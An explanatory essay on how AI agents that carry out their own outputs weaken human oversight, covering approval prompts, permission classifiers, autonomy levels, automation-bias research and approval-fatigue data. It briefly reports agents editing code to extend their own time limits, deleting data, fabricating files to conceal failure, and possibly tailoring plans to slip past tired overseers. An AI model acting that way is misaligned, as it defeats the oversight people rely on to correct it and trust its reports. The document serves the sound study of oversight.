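# How executable AI outputs weaken human oversight

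## What changes when an AI's output is carried out instead of read?

An AI agent is a system built around a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal over several steps. It runs commands, edits files, sends messages and spends money. Human oversight means people monitoring, checking, stopping or overriding such a system. Companies and lawmakers rely on it as a main safeguard for agents, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk AI. With a chatbot, oversight mostly meant reading an answer before acting on it. An agent acts on its own answers, so the person overseeing it has a different job and often less time to do it.

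### One task, done twice

Suppose a programmer's disk is full, and much of the space is used by Docker, which runs software in isolated packages called containers. The programmer asks a chatbot what to do, and it replies with one line: `docker system prune -a --volumes`.

The command does nothing until the programmer copies it, pastes it into a terminal and presses Enter. Even then, Docker's documentation shows that it first prints a warning, which lists what it will delete (stopped containers, unused networks and images, the build cache, and any anonymous volume that no container uses) and asks "Are you sure you want to continue?" By default, Docker doesn't delete volumes, where containers keep their data, because one may hold something important that no container is using. The user has to add the `--volumes` option to include them. A programmer who remembers that last month's test database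 is in such a volume can type "n" to cancel.

An agent with terminal access, given the same request, measures what is filling the disk, finds Docker's files and runs `docker system prune -a --volumes --force`. The `--force` option skips the confirmation question. An agent has a practical reason to add it, since a command that waits for a typed answer can stall an unattended run. Without it, the agent could still type the "y" itself. The command deletes the database before the programmer reads the agent's summary of how many gigabytes are free.

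A command can do the same thing to the disk whether a programmer or an agent runs it. But when programmers had to run commands themselves, every command passed through someone who had a chance to object. Nobody designed this checkpoint. It was a side effect of the manual work, which an agent removes. When a model has no tools, Granados (2026) writes, it lists the steps and "you become its hands". Granados counts this as waste, with some reason, because a model that cannot see the machine has to guess at its state, and the user loses hours to coordinating and checking. Avoiding that work is much of the reason to use an agent.

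Human review was never a strong check, since people can paste a command from a web forum without reading it closely. But they still know that the command ran, when it ran, and on which machine, so they have somewhere to start looking when things break. With an agent, that awareness no longer comes automatically. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, makes a corresponding distinction between chatbots, which often cause harm when people act on what they read, and agents, which can cause it directly. London Business School's *Who's in charge?*, written for managers, describes the change as a move "from advice risk to execution risk".

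*Executable output* is AI output that a computer carries out directly, such as a command, a code change or a payment request. Whether a line of text counts as executable depends on what surrounds the model. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write the whole arrangement as

$$S = (M, H, E, U)$$

where *M* is the model, *H* the harness (the software that gives the model its context and tools and applies its permissions), *E* the environment in which actions take effect, and *U* the person or institution that delegates the task. The chatbot and the agent in the disk example can share the same *M* and produce nearly the same characters. Their harnesses differ: one displays the text and the other sends it to a terminal. So a better model does not by itself put the checkpoint back, though it may reduce how often anyone needs it.

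### The agent's cycle, and where a person can step in

Agents work in a loop. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, describes one such loop. The user states a goal, and the model forms a plan, which may be written out or may be only a next step. The model then issues a *tool call*, a single request to a program or service, for example to run a command or send an email. The harness carries out the call and feeds the result back to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. The loop repeats until the model returns a final answer. If the user writes "fix the failing tests", Claude Code might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. The *trace* is the record of the plans, stated reasoning, tool calls and results.

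In the disk task, the programmer could step in at six points. Before the run, the programmer can set limits, such as forbidding deletion commands or confining the agent to one folder. Once the agent has a plan, the programmer can read it and approve it or send it back. When the agent is about to run the prune command, the harness can show an *approval prompt*, which pauses the agent until a person allows or refuses the action. During the run, the programmer can watch the trace and can also interrupt the agent. In Claude Code, pressing Esc cancels the tool call in progress, whereas a typed correction waits until the current calls have finished. When the agent reports back, the programmer can inspect both the agent's summary and the disk itself.

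Real products offer these points unevenly. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they reviewed. Four had no documented way, despite running autonomously, and on some enterprise platforms the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. Three command-line agents asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands. Four browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments. Ten of the 30 showed a detailed trace of actions with visible reasoning. The researchers relied on public documentation up to the end of 2025 and did no hands-on testing, so some agents may have features that their documentation doesn't mention.

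Recent versions of Claude Code now start interactive terminal sessions in "auto" mode by default. In this mode, a *permission classifier*, an automated check, reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user. A programmer who wants to approve each shell command before it runs has to switch to "manual" mode.

Technical standards let whoever builds the product decide whether and how to involve a human in tool calls. The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting models to tools that 20 of the 30 indexed agents support, treats tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can discover and invoke them automatically. Its July 2026 specification says that there "SHOULD" always be a human in the loop who can deny a tool call. In such documents, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, and the protocol requires no particular way of involving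 the user.

A *human in the loop* is a person who has to take part, usually by approving, before the system proceeds. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, July 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, distinguishes this from a human *on* the loop, who watches from a distance and interrupts when necessary, and a human *in command*, who is responsible for the wider consequences of using the system. Even the narrow term covers several jobs, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces to three traditions. In aviation, the human was there to prevent unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, to authorize consequential actions; and in machine learning, to provide feedback for training. An agent's user has all three jobs while also trying to get work done. The programmer with the full disk, for example, has to check that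 the agent's actions are safe while also wanting the disk cleared quickly.

### What effective oversight takes

Putting a person at one of the six points does not settle whether that person can do anything useful there. *Effective oversight* is supervision in which the person can in fact notice, stop and repair errors. Passi and Singh break it into four components:

- Knowledge: an adequate understanding of what the agent can do, how it works, where it tends to fail and what its controls do. For the disk task this includes knowing what `--volumes` deletes.
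- Observation: seeing the agent's intermediate steps, assumptions and tool use as well as its final output, and being able to interpret them.
- Control: directing how the agent works, by limiting its tools and data, requiring confirmation for some actions and forbidding others.
- Intervention: stepping in to pause, redirect, revise, roll back or shut down the agent before errors compound.

Passi and Singh's central claim is that intervention depends on the other three, and that builders tend to provide it without them. Their example is OpenAI's July 2025 announcement of ChatGPT's agent mode, which assured users that "you're always in control" because the agent asks permission before consequential actions and the user can interrupt it, take over the browser or stop the task. These are all forms of control or intervention, and none helps the user understand what the agent has been doing. Passi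 and Singh think the imbalance exists partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of an agent's work, and partly because the market rewards seamless completion.

Understanding matters because of the *goal-plan-execution gap*, the difference between what a user asks an agent to do and what the agent does. A user who hands over a goal delegates both the action and the judgment about which procedure to follow. Things can go wrong when the model turns the goal into a plan, and again when the agent turns the plan into actions.

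In the disk example, the error began in the plan. The programmer asked the agent to "free up some space" without adding "and keep my database", which seemed too obvious to say, and the agent took "no container uses this volume" to mean "nobody needs this volume". Passi and Singh cite a similar error in the AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster. A sound plan can still go wrong at execution. The AI Incident Database includes a user's account from December 2025 of the coding agent Antigravity, which set out to clear a project's cache in a mode that asks for no confirmation and wiped the whole D: drive. Reviewing the plan would not have helped, because clearing the cache was a reasonable thing to do. Only someone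 who read the actual command and noticed the path in it could have caught the error.

A pause button has the same problem. A programmer watching the agent, ready to press Esc, would see some disk measurements, then a cleanup command that looks routine, then Docker's closing line with the total space reclaimed. A larger total looks like better work, even when part of it was the database. Nothing on the screen shows when to press the key, and a person who knows neither what the volume held nor what the option does could watch the entire run attentively and still miss the moment. Zhu and Cai make a compatible point when they warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

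Control can make up for some missing observation, because a rule that blocks `--volumes` works whether or not anyone is watching. But somebody has to think of the rule first, and Passi and Singh accept that users cannot spell out every constraint without losing the benefit of delegating. They argue for their framework from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where one agent reached an acceptable number by an unacceptable method. They do not estimate how much each component of the framework contributes to catching errors.

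### Five roles for the user

Developers decide how much a person takes part in an agent's work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without user involvement. The paper distinguishes autonomy from capability and from *agency*, the capacity to form and carry out intentions, which depends partly on the agent's tools. Even a very capable agent has low autonomy if it has to consult its user before every action, while a program that can only call a calculator has low agency but high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised.

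Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user's role. To compare the levels, they keep the model, the tools and the request the same and vary only the division of labor. In each case, the user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Offers search terms, summaries and code completions while the user works | Everything; the user plans and drives the work |
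| L2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on its share of the tasks | Edit the plan, keep some tasks, take over the agent's work at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking for the user's expertise and preferences | Comment, pause, request changes; possibly no direct takeover |
| L4 | Approver | Shows its plan for information only; stops for blockers such as logins and for consequential actions | Specify in advance what needs approval; allow, refuse, supply credentials |
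| L5 | Observer | Makes every decision and works around obstacles alone | Read the activity log, press an emergency off-switch |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses Feng's levels to sort companies' in-house agents by risk, traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment. The labels can mislead because scales differ in whose role they name. In a scale listed in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), "consultant" refers to the AI, which acts only when a human invokes it, whereas in Feng's scale it refers to the user, and the agent takes the initiative.

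Staufer and colleagues placed their 30 agents on Feng's scale. Chat assistants were mostly at L1 to L3 and browser agents at L4 to L5. People configure enterprise agents by hand at L1 or L2, but after deployment many run at L3 to L5, triggered by an incoming email or a database change with nobody present. A single chat window can also span several levels. ChatGPT answers questions at L1 and acts on websites at up to L4 in the same window, so a user may not anticipate which request will have consequences outside the conversation.

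Feng and colleagues doubt that moving from L5 down to L4 always restores human oversight. They criticize company safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, that set risk thresholds by what a system can accomplish autonomously. Under such a test, an L5 agent that can earn money on its own would look more dangerous than an L4 agent that fails to. But if the L4 agent needs only a simple approval from the user to succeed, the two carry similar risks.

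This claim rests on one sentence of reasoning, with no experiment to support it. For harmful actions that nobody intended, simple arithmetic shows what it depends on. Let *p* be the share of an agent's proposed actions that would do harm, and *r* the share of those harmful proposals that the approver refuses. The share of proposed actions that are harmful and go ahead is then *p*(1 − *r*). Since *r* is zero for an agent that needs no approval, requiring approval makes an agent safer only to the extent that it raises *r*. A prompt on a screen cannot guarantee that, because *r* depends on what the approver knows, sees and has time to consider. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems at L4. Another open problem they list arises earlier, because the agent has to recognize which actions are consequential enough to ask about. If it classifies `docker system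 prune` as routine cleaning, the programmer is never asked to approve it.

Zhu and Cai object to the scale itself, arguing that a single measure of autonomy hides the variables that matter most for risk. They would rate a system separately on the authority it holds (from recommending, through reversible action under approval, to direct action), on how long its goals and credentials persist, and on how closely its environment connects to things that people cannot reset. An L5 agent in a sealed test environment may be harmless, as Feng and colleagues also allow, while an L4 agent with a company's bank login may not be. Mitchell and colleagues object that formal accounts of the user's changing role leave out the mental effort it requires. An approver has to judge each decision as an expert in the task would, foresee side effects and keep track of a plan that somebody else made. The levels are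 useful for describing what a design permits the user to do, but they don't measure whether the user can manage it.

### Review, interrupt, correct

At any level, a supervisor needs to be able to *review* an action, a plan or a finished result well enough to tell good from bad, *interrupt* an action before it finishes, and *correct* the effects of an error once it is discovered. Limits set in advance reduce how much the supervisor has to review, interrupt and correct.

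The abilities can partly substitute for one another. If every action were easy to undo, a supervisor could review loosely and fix mistakes afterward, and an agent that never took a wrong step would need no off-switch. Each ability can also fail on its own. In the disk task, the programmer could have reviewed the command, given a prompt and some knowledge of Docker. Interrupting it would have meant catching a command that may finish within seconds. Correcting the mistake requires something to restore from. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it and can rewind those edits, but Anthropic warns that actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments have no such checkpoint. The snapshots cover only file changes, and the agent deleted the volume with a shell command, so the test database can't be recovered unless the programmer kept a backup.

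## What did research on automation find about people who supervise machines?

The programmer in the disk example used to type commands and now watches an agent run them. Pilots and chemical plant operators went through a similar change decades ago. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how well people keep watch, and most of their findings are discouraging. But several of the best-known effects appear only under particular conditions, and overseeing an agent matches some of those conditions better than others.

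### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automation makes people worse at the tasks it usually leaves them, which are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial plants where engineers had automated normal operation and kept a human operator for emergencies. Engineers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much of the work as they can and leave operators with whatever they can't work out how to automate.

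Operators need manual skill to take over from an automated system, and that skill fades without use. Experienced operators can move a plant from one setting to another with very few adjustments, while novices make its output swing around the target. An expert who has only monitored for a long time may have become a novice again. Because operators take over when something has already gone wrong, they need more skill than ordinary manual control requires. Their knowledge of the plant fades too, since people quickly recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this experience, and reported a worry that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

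Operators who take over suddenly also lack a current picture of the plant, which takes time to form. Operators who controlled a plant manually might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. The picture they built consisted mostly of predictions and decisions they could use later.

Bainbridge thought that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Alarms can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Even a fully attentive operator can't check a control computer's decisions as it makes them, because companies install the computer to decide faster than a person and weigh more factors. The operator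 can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

The last irony is that the systems that least often need human intervention may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice on the job.

Bainbridge's paper draws on other people's studies and on observation, not on a new experiment. One of its examples is a plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. The paper's points about memory and current knowledge apply more directly to someone approving shell commands than its points about hand control, which matter little in that job. A programmer who no longer manages Docker by hand has little reason to remember what `--volumes` deletes, and one who hasn't followed the agent's measurements doesn't know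 which volumes matter.

### What the experiments measured

The half-hour figure comes from Norman Mackworth, who studied radar operators missing signals late in a watch. In his best-known test, people watched a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened 12 times in each half hour. They missed about one jump in six during the first half hour and about one in four after that. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. "Impossible" overstates it, because people who still catch almost three signals in four at the end of two hours are unreliable but could still be of some use to a safety system.

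People also miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to find tools in cluttered images modeled on luggage X-rays. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. This *prevalence effect* arises because people who seldom find anything give up on each image sooner. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it depends on how rare the target is and doesn't need a long watch to appear.

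When tools are rarer, searchers miss a larger share of them but fewer in total. If half of 1,000 images contain a tool, searchers catch 465 of the 500 tools and miss 35. If one image in a hundred contains a tool, they catch 7 of the 10 and miss 3. In the earlier formula, *p*(1 − *r*), the fall in *p* outweighs the fall in *r*. So a company that improves its agent may well end up with fewer harmful actions overall, but it can't assume that its reviewers will catch the same share of those that remain. This calculation also doesn't account for some errors doing far more harm than others. The percentages themselves won't transfer, because finding a tool in a picture is a different skill from finding a bad option in a command.

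People in these two experiments searched unaided. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied how well people catch the failures of an automated monitor. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions, some of which it missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing what it had missed.

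The researchers called this *complacency*, which here means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. In the same paper, however, people caught the failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. Complacency appeared when other work competed for their attention. This is a concern for the oversight of agents, because many people delegate a task so that they can do something else. But an agent's reliability is seldom constant in the experiment's sense. It may handle one task well and the next one badly, and a user who sees it make a mistake has a reason to keep checking.

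*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. It leads to errors of commission, when a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the system raised no warning. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Both occur in experts as well as novices. Simple practice doesn't remove complacency, and training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. Automation bias also affects teams, so adding a second reviewer doesn't guarantee an independent judgment.

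People can also lose track of a task while watching it closely. Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people work on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision, and then made the program fail. Afterward, people who had relied on it were slower to decide for themselves. This is the *out-of-the-loop problem*, the loss of awareness and readiness in people who monitor a task instead of doing it. The delay was associated with low *situation awareness*, which is the ability to notice the relevant facts, understand what they mean and anticipate what comes next. How much control people kept over the task strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was the shift from actively working on information to passively receiving it.

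The effect of automation also depends on which part of the work the machine takes over. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had 30 people run a simulated control task at various levels of automation and made the automation fail several times. While the automation worked, people benefited most from having the computer carry out the actions. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered worse. Agents are designed to carry out actions, and they usually do much of the planning too.

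Suppose the programmer approves the command that deletes the database. Any of these effects could be responsible, and each would leave different evidence. If the programmer would have caught the `--volumes` option in the first ten minutes but missed it in the second hour, the likely cause is the vigilance decrement. If they were answering email and trusted the agent to work unsupervised, they were complacent. If they read the option and had a doubt, but dropped it because the agent had described the command as safe, they showed automation bias. If they read every word carefully but no longer knew what each volume held, they lacked situation awareness. A rest break might help with the vigilance decrement but wouldn't restore situation awareness.

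### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues restate the irony of automation for agents as "oversight degrades the overseer," meaning that supervising agents weakens the abilities people need to do it.

Their argument starts from the mental effort of approving an agent's work. Agents produce long, dense records faster than people can read them, so overseers take shortcuts. In one cited study, experienced developers treated an agent's written plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts cause no immediate harm while the agent does well. But overseers get less practice at looking for evidence and weighing alternatives. They gradually lose the knowledge they need to recognize an unsafe shortcut, and people new to the field never develop it. Both are then poorly prepared when an unusual failure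 occurs.

This position paper reviews other people's research and reports no new experiment. It combines two claims about different time scales. The first is that attention and awareness decline while a person supervises. The laboratory studies support this, within the limits already described, and so do reports of approval fatigue among users of coding agents. The second is that months of working with AI leave people less able to judge the work. For this, Mitchell and colleagues cite research on critical thinking, a study of doctors in Poland, and brain recordings that showed weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Brain connectivity is only indirect evidence of the ability to judge an agent's work. The Polish study is more direct, because it measured what doctors did when the AI was off.

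### Do people lose skill when AI helps them?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. This let the researchers compare unassisted examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with those from the three months after.

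The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

Still, other things changed in those months. Poland suspended its screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed capacity for patients on waiting lists. The centers' total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The researchers still found the drop after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The two centers with the highest starting rates had the largest drops. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results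 to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed.

The second-period examinations that used AI are harder to interpret. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, below the unassisted rate of 28.4% from before the tool was introduced, though the adjusted difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unassisted work had already declined. But a change in patients or workload that lowered detection both with and without AI could also explain the figure, and a before-and-after study can't distinguish between these explanations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

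A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more. This is quicker than counting adenomas, which have to be confirmed in a laboratory.

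| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. Six doctors found less than before, five found more and two were unchanged. The trial doesn't rule out a loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced group allows a fall to roughly 23%, almost as large as the Polish drop. The inexperienced doctors were also learning on the job for about two years, which could have hidden some decline.

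Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. An effect that appears during a period of AI use and goes away afterward would fit both results. It would also suggest that the Polish doctors had changed how they looked for polyps but kept their ability. Budzyń and colleagues cite experiments that fit this reading. One found reduced eye movements when AI was marking polyps, and another found that readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. The difference between habit and ability matters for overseers because a person can presumably recover a habit of looking faster than lost expertise. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study followed doctors who had used AI for many years or had trained with it from the start.

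For people still learning, the evidence is mixed too. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking an AI, then alone again. In the last phase, those who had asked for help got 3.42 items right per minute, against 3.86 for those who hadn't. The researchers randomized what the help cost, but people chose whether to ask, so the gap may exist because weaker solvers asked more. Whatever the cause, judging people by their results with AI would have overestimated how well they did without it. A manager who judges an overseer's competence by the work they produce with an agent could make the same mistake.

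*Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) compared 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 who learned Python with or without an AI code generator. On an unassisted test the day after training, the two groups did about equally well. A week later, the AI group scored higher on writing code (59.1% against 49.8%) and on modifying it (47.5% against 34.8%), but neither difference was statistically significant. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) includes a trial in which students who had used ChatGPT scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on an unassisted skills test.

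These results contradict the blanket claim that AI use destroys skill. A narrower claim about people who supervise agents might still hold, since these studies included no such people. The doctors steered the instrument themselves and looked at every stretch of the colon, and the students were trying to learn. A person who delegates a whole job to an agent does less of the work than any of them, and usually cares more about getting the result than about learning. That could make the loss of skill worse, but these studies don't measure it.

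### When approvals become training data

The most original part of Mitchell and colleagues' argument is that careless approvals can change the model itself. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they often judge deployed agents by how many tasks the agents complete and how often users disapprove. A tired overseer may approve a doubtful plan because it reads well, when an alert one might have withheld approval. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training can push the model toward confident summaries, fewer interruptions and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Such outputs make the next overseer less careful and the next approvals less reliable. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a developer optimizes for approval but wants well-checked, correct action.

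A little arithmetic shows when the loop would start to matter. Keep *r* as the share of harmful proposals that the overseer refuses, and let *f* be the share of harmless proposals that the same person refuses. Harmless proposals then win approval at a rate of 1 − *f* and harmful ones at 1 − *r*, so a training process that rewards approval favors the harmless ones by

$$(1 - f) - (1 - r) = r - f$$

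In a hypothetical example, an alert overseer refuses 80% of harmful proposals and 5% of harmless ones, a gap of 75 percentage points. When tired, the same person refuses only 10% and 2%, a gap of 8 points. Suppose a smoother summary raises the approval rate by 10 points whatever the plan contains. This hardly matters when the overseer is alert. When the overseer is tired, a harmful plan with a smooth summary is approved more often than a harmless plan with a plain one, and training rewards the smoothness. In general, the loop takes hold once a plan's presentation affects approval more than its harmfulness does.

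The evidence for the links in this cycle is uneven. It is well established that people check less carefully under some conditions. There is also some evidence, from chatbots, that people like what weakens their judgment. Mitchell and colleagues cite one study in which users preferred and trusted chatbots that validated them too readily, and another in which users gave good ratings to conversations that had left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality. The paper makes the link between approving an agent's action and training its successor conditional ("if such approvals are treated as evidence of success") and gives no example of a developer training on approval prompts. Its diagram of the whole cycle is fairly labeled "potential". Developers could test for the cycle by tracking whether an agent's style changes as its users tire, as the paper proposes.

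The paper notes that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models, and treats this as a reason to doubt that human feedback will keep correcting errors. But if fewer human approvals reach training, careless ones also do less damage there, which weakens the loop. The AI judges could also overrate fluent summaries, but human fatigue wouldn't be the cause.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that a model might learn which failures its overseers are likely to miss, then choose its plans, explanations or timing to avoid notice. Experiments have shown agents concealing failure from the people they work for, for example by fabricating files or presenting unsupported results, but the idea that an agent could tailor this to a particular overseer's lapses is conjecture.

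### Will people adapt?

People learned when to trust search engines and autocomplete, and they may also learn when to trust agents. On this view, the current difficulties are real but modest, and companies that redesign their products around them would be responding to temporary problems.

Mitchell and colleagues give three replies. First, a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize, and keeping track of a plan is much harder than judging a page. Second, reports of lost attention and declining skill are already appearing, which is consistent with the brain recordings. Third, agents may be changing too fast for people to catch up. They cite a finding that efforts to improve models' reasoning also increased "tool hallucination", in which a model invents tools, calls real ones incorrectly or misreports what they returned.

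The first reply shows that the task is harder than using a search engine, but people do adapt to hard tasks. The second shows that the effects exist now, a point already conceded in the objection. The third is stronger, but it depends on a forecast about two rates of change, and a new model can just as well remove an old kind of error.

Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts also show complacency and automation bias, and that the obvious remedies don't eliminate either. People do adjust to how a machine behaves. Parasuraman and colleagues found that participants stayed more alert when an automated monitor's reliability varied than when it was constant. But that adjustment depends on seeing the machine fail. A programmer whose agent has cleaned the disk fifty times without trouble has adapted by no longer reading the command, and has seen no failure that would prompt them to start reading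 it again.

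## Do people read the actions they are asked to approve?

A 2026 experiment tested how common it is for people to stop reading the commands they are asked to approve. Anthropic reported it in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that a permission classifier would take over most approvals in its coding agent. Each of 1,053 paid testers received one dangerous command among ordinary approval prompts, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it.

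### One dangerous command per person

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own code or projects in it. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behavior. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

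The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the tester had approved. The tester refused 6 commands that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A company might use both, with a person as the second check. Here the classifier caught 937 commands and missed 116. The person would have caught 6 of those 116, and the other 110 would still have passed. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Six cases is a small sample, but it suggests that the commands a classifier misses are also harder for people to spot.

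The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention that comes from answering many approval prompts.

But each tester saw only one planted command, so different people saw it early and late. Anthropic doesn't say how the experimenters chose when to show it. If they chose at random, the extra prompts probably caused the drop. If the timing depended on how many prompts a tester got through, the late group may contain more people who click quickly.

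Fatigue within the session also explains little of the overall result. If everyone had refused at the early rate of 17%, about 179 testers would have stopped the command instead of 143. The difference of 36 is 4% of the 910 approvals. The other 96% must have other causes. For example, testers may have approved out of habit, read the command without understanding it, or known that none of their own work was at risk.

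### What users do with real prompts

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Users may have become less careful since then, or the agent may have started proposing fewer commands worth refusing. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

Many users have also set up Claude Code to show them fewer prompts. They write allow-rules, which let it run certain kinds of commands without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule for shell commands, and Anthropic says this share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. It reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules like `Bash(python:*)`, which allows every command that starts with "python". (It is unclear from the wording whether these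 are shares of all active users or only of those with rules.) A Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger, so a rule like this permits almost anything.

A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% is hard to interpret because "don't ask again" may cover only a single harmless command.

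OpenAI has seen similar habits among users of its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside the company allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed a command that launches another Codex agent with no approvals.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that a failure of user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of those cases, and the prompt gave too little information to support a decision in 31, with some overlap between the two groups. For example, a prompt to approve `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it doesn't show the code that the script will run. Incident reports can't show how risky automatic approval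 is, because they leave out the sessions that went well.

People who turn off approval prompts may also still be supervising the agent, but in a different way. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an account of Anthropic's usage data, new users let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop checking each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong.

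Users vary in how carefully they say they read permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another, with three hours to deliver work, planned to read nothing and see afterward whether it ran.

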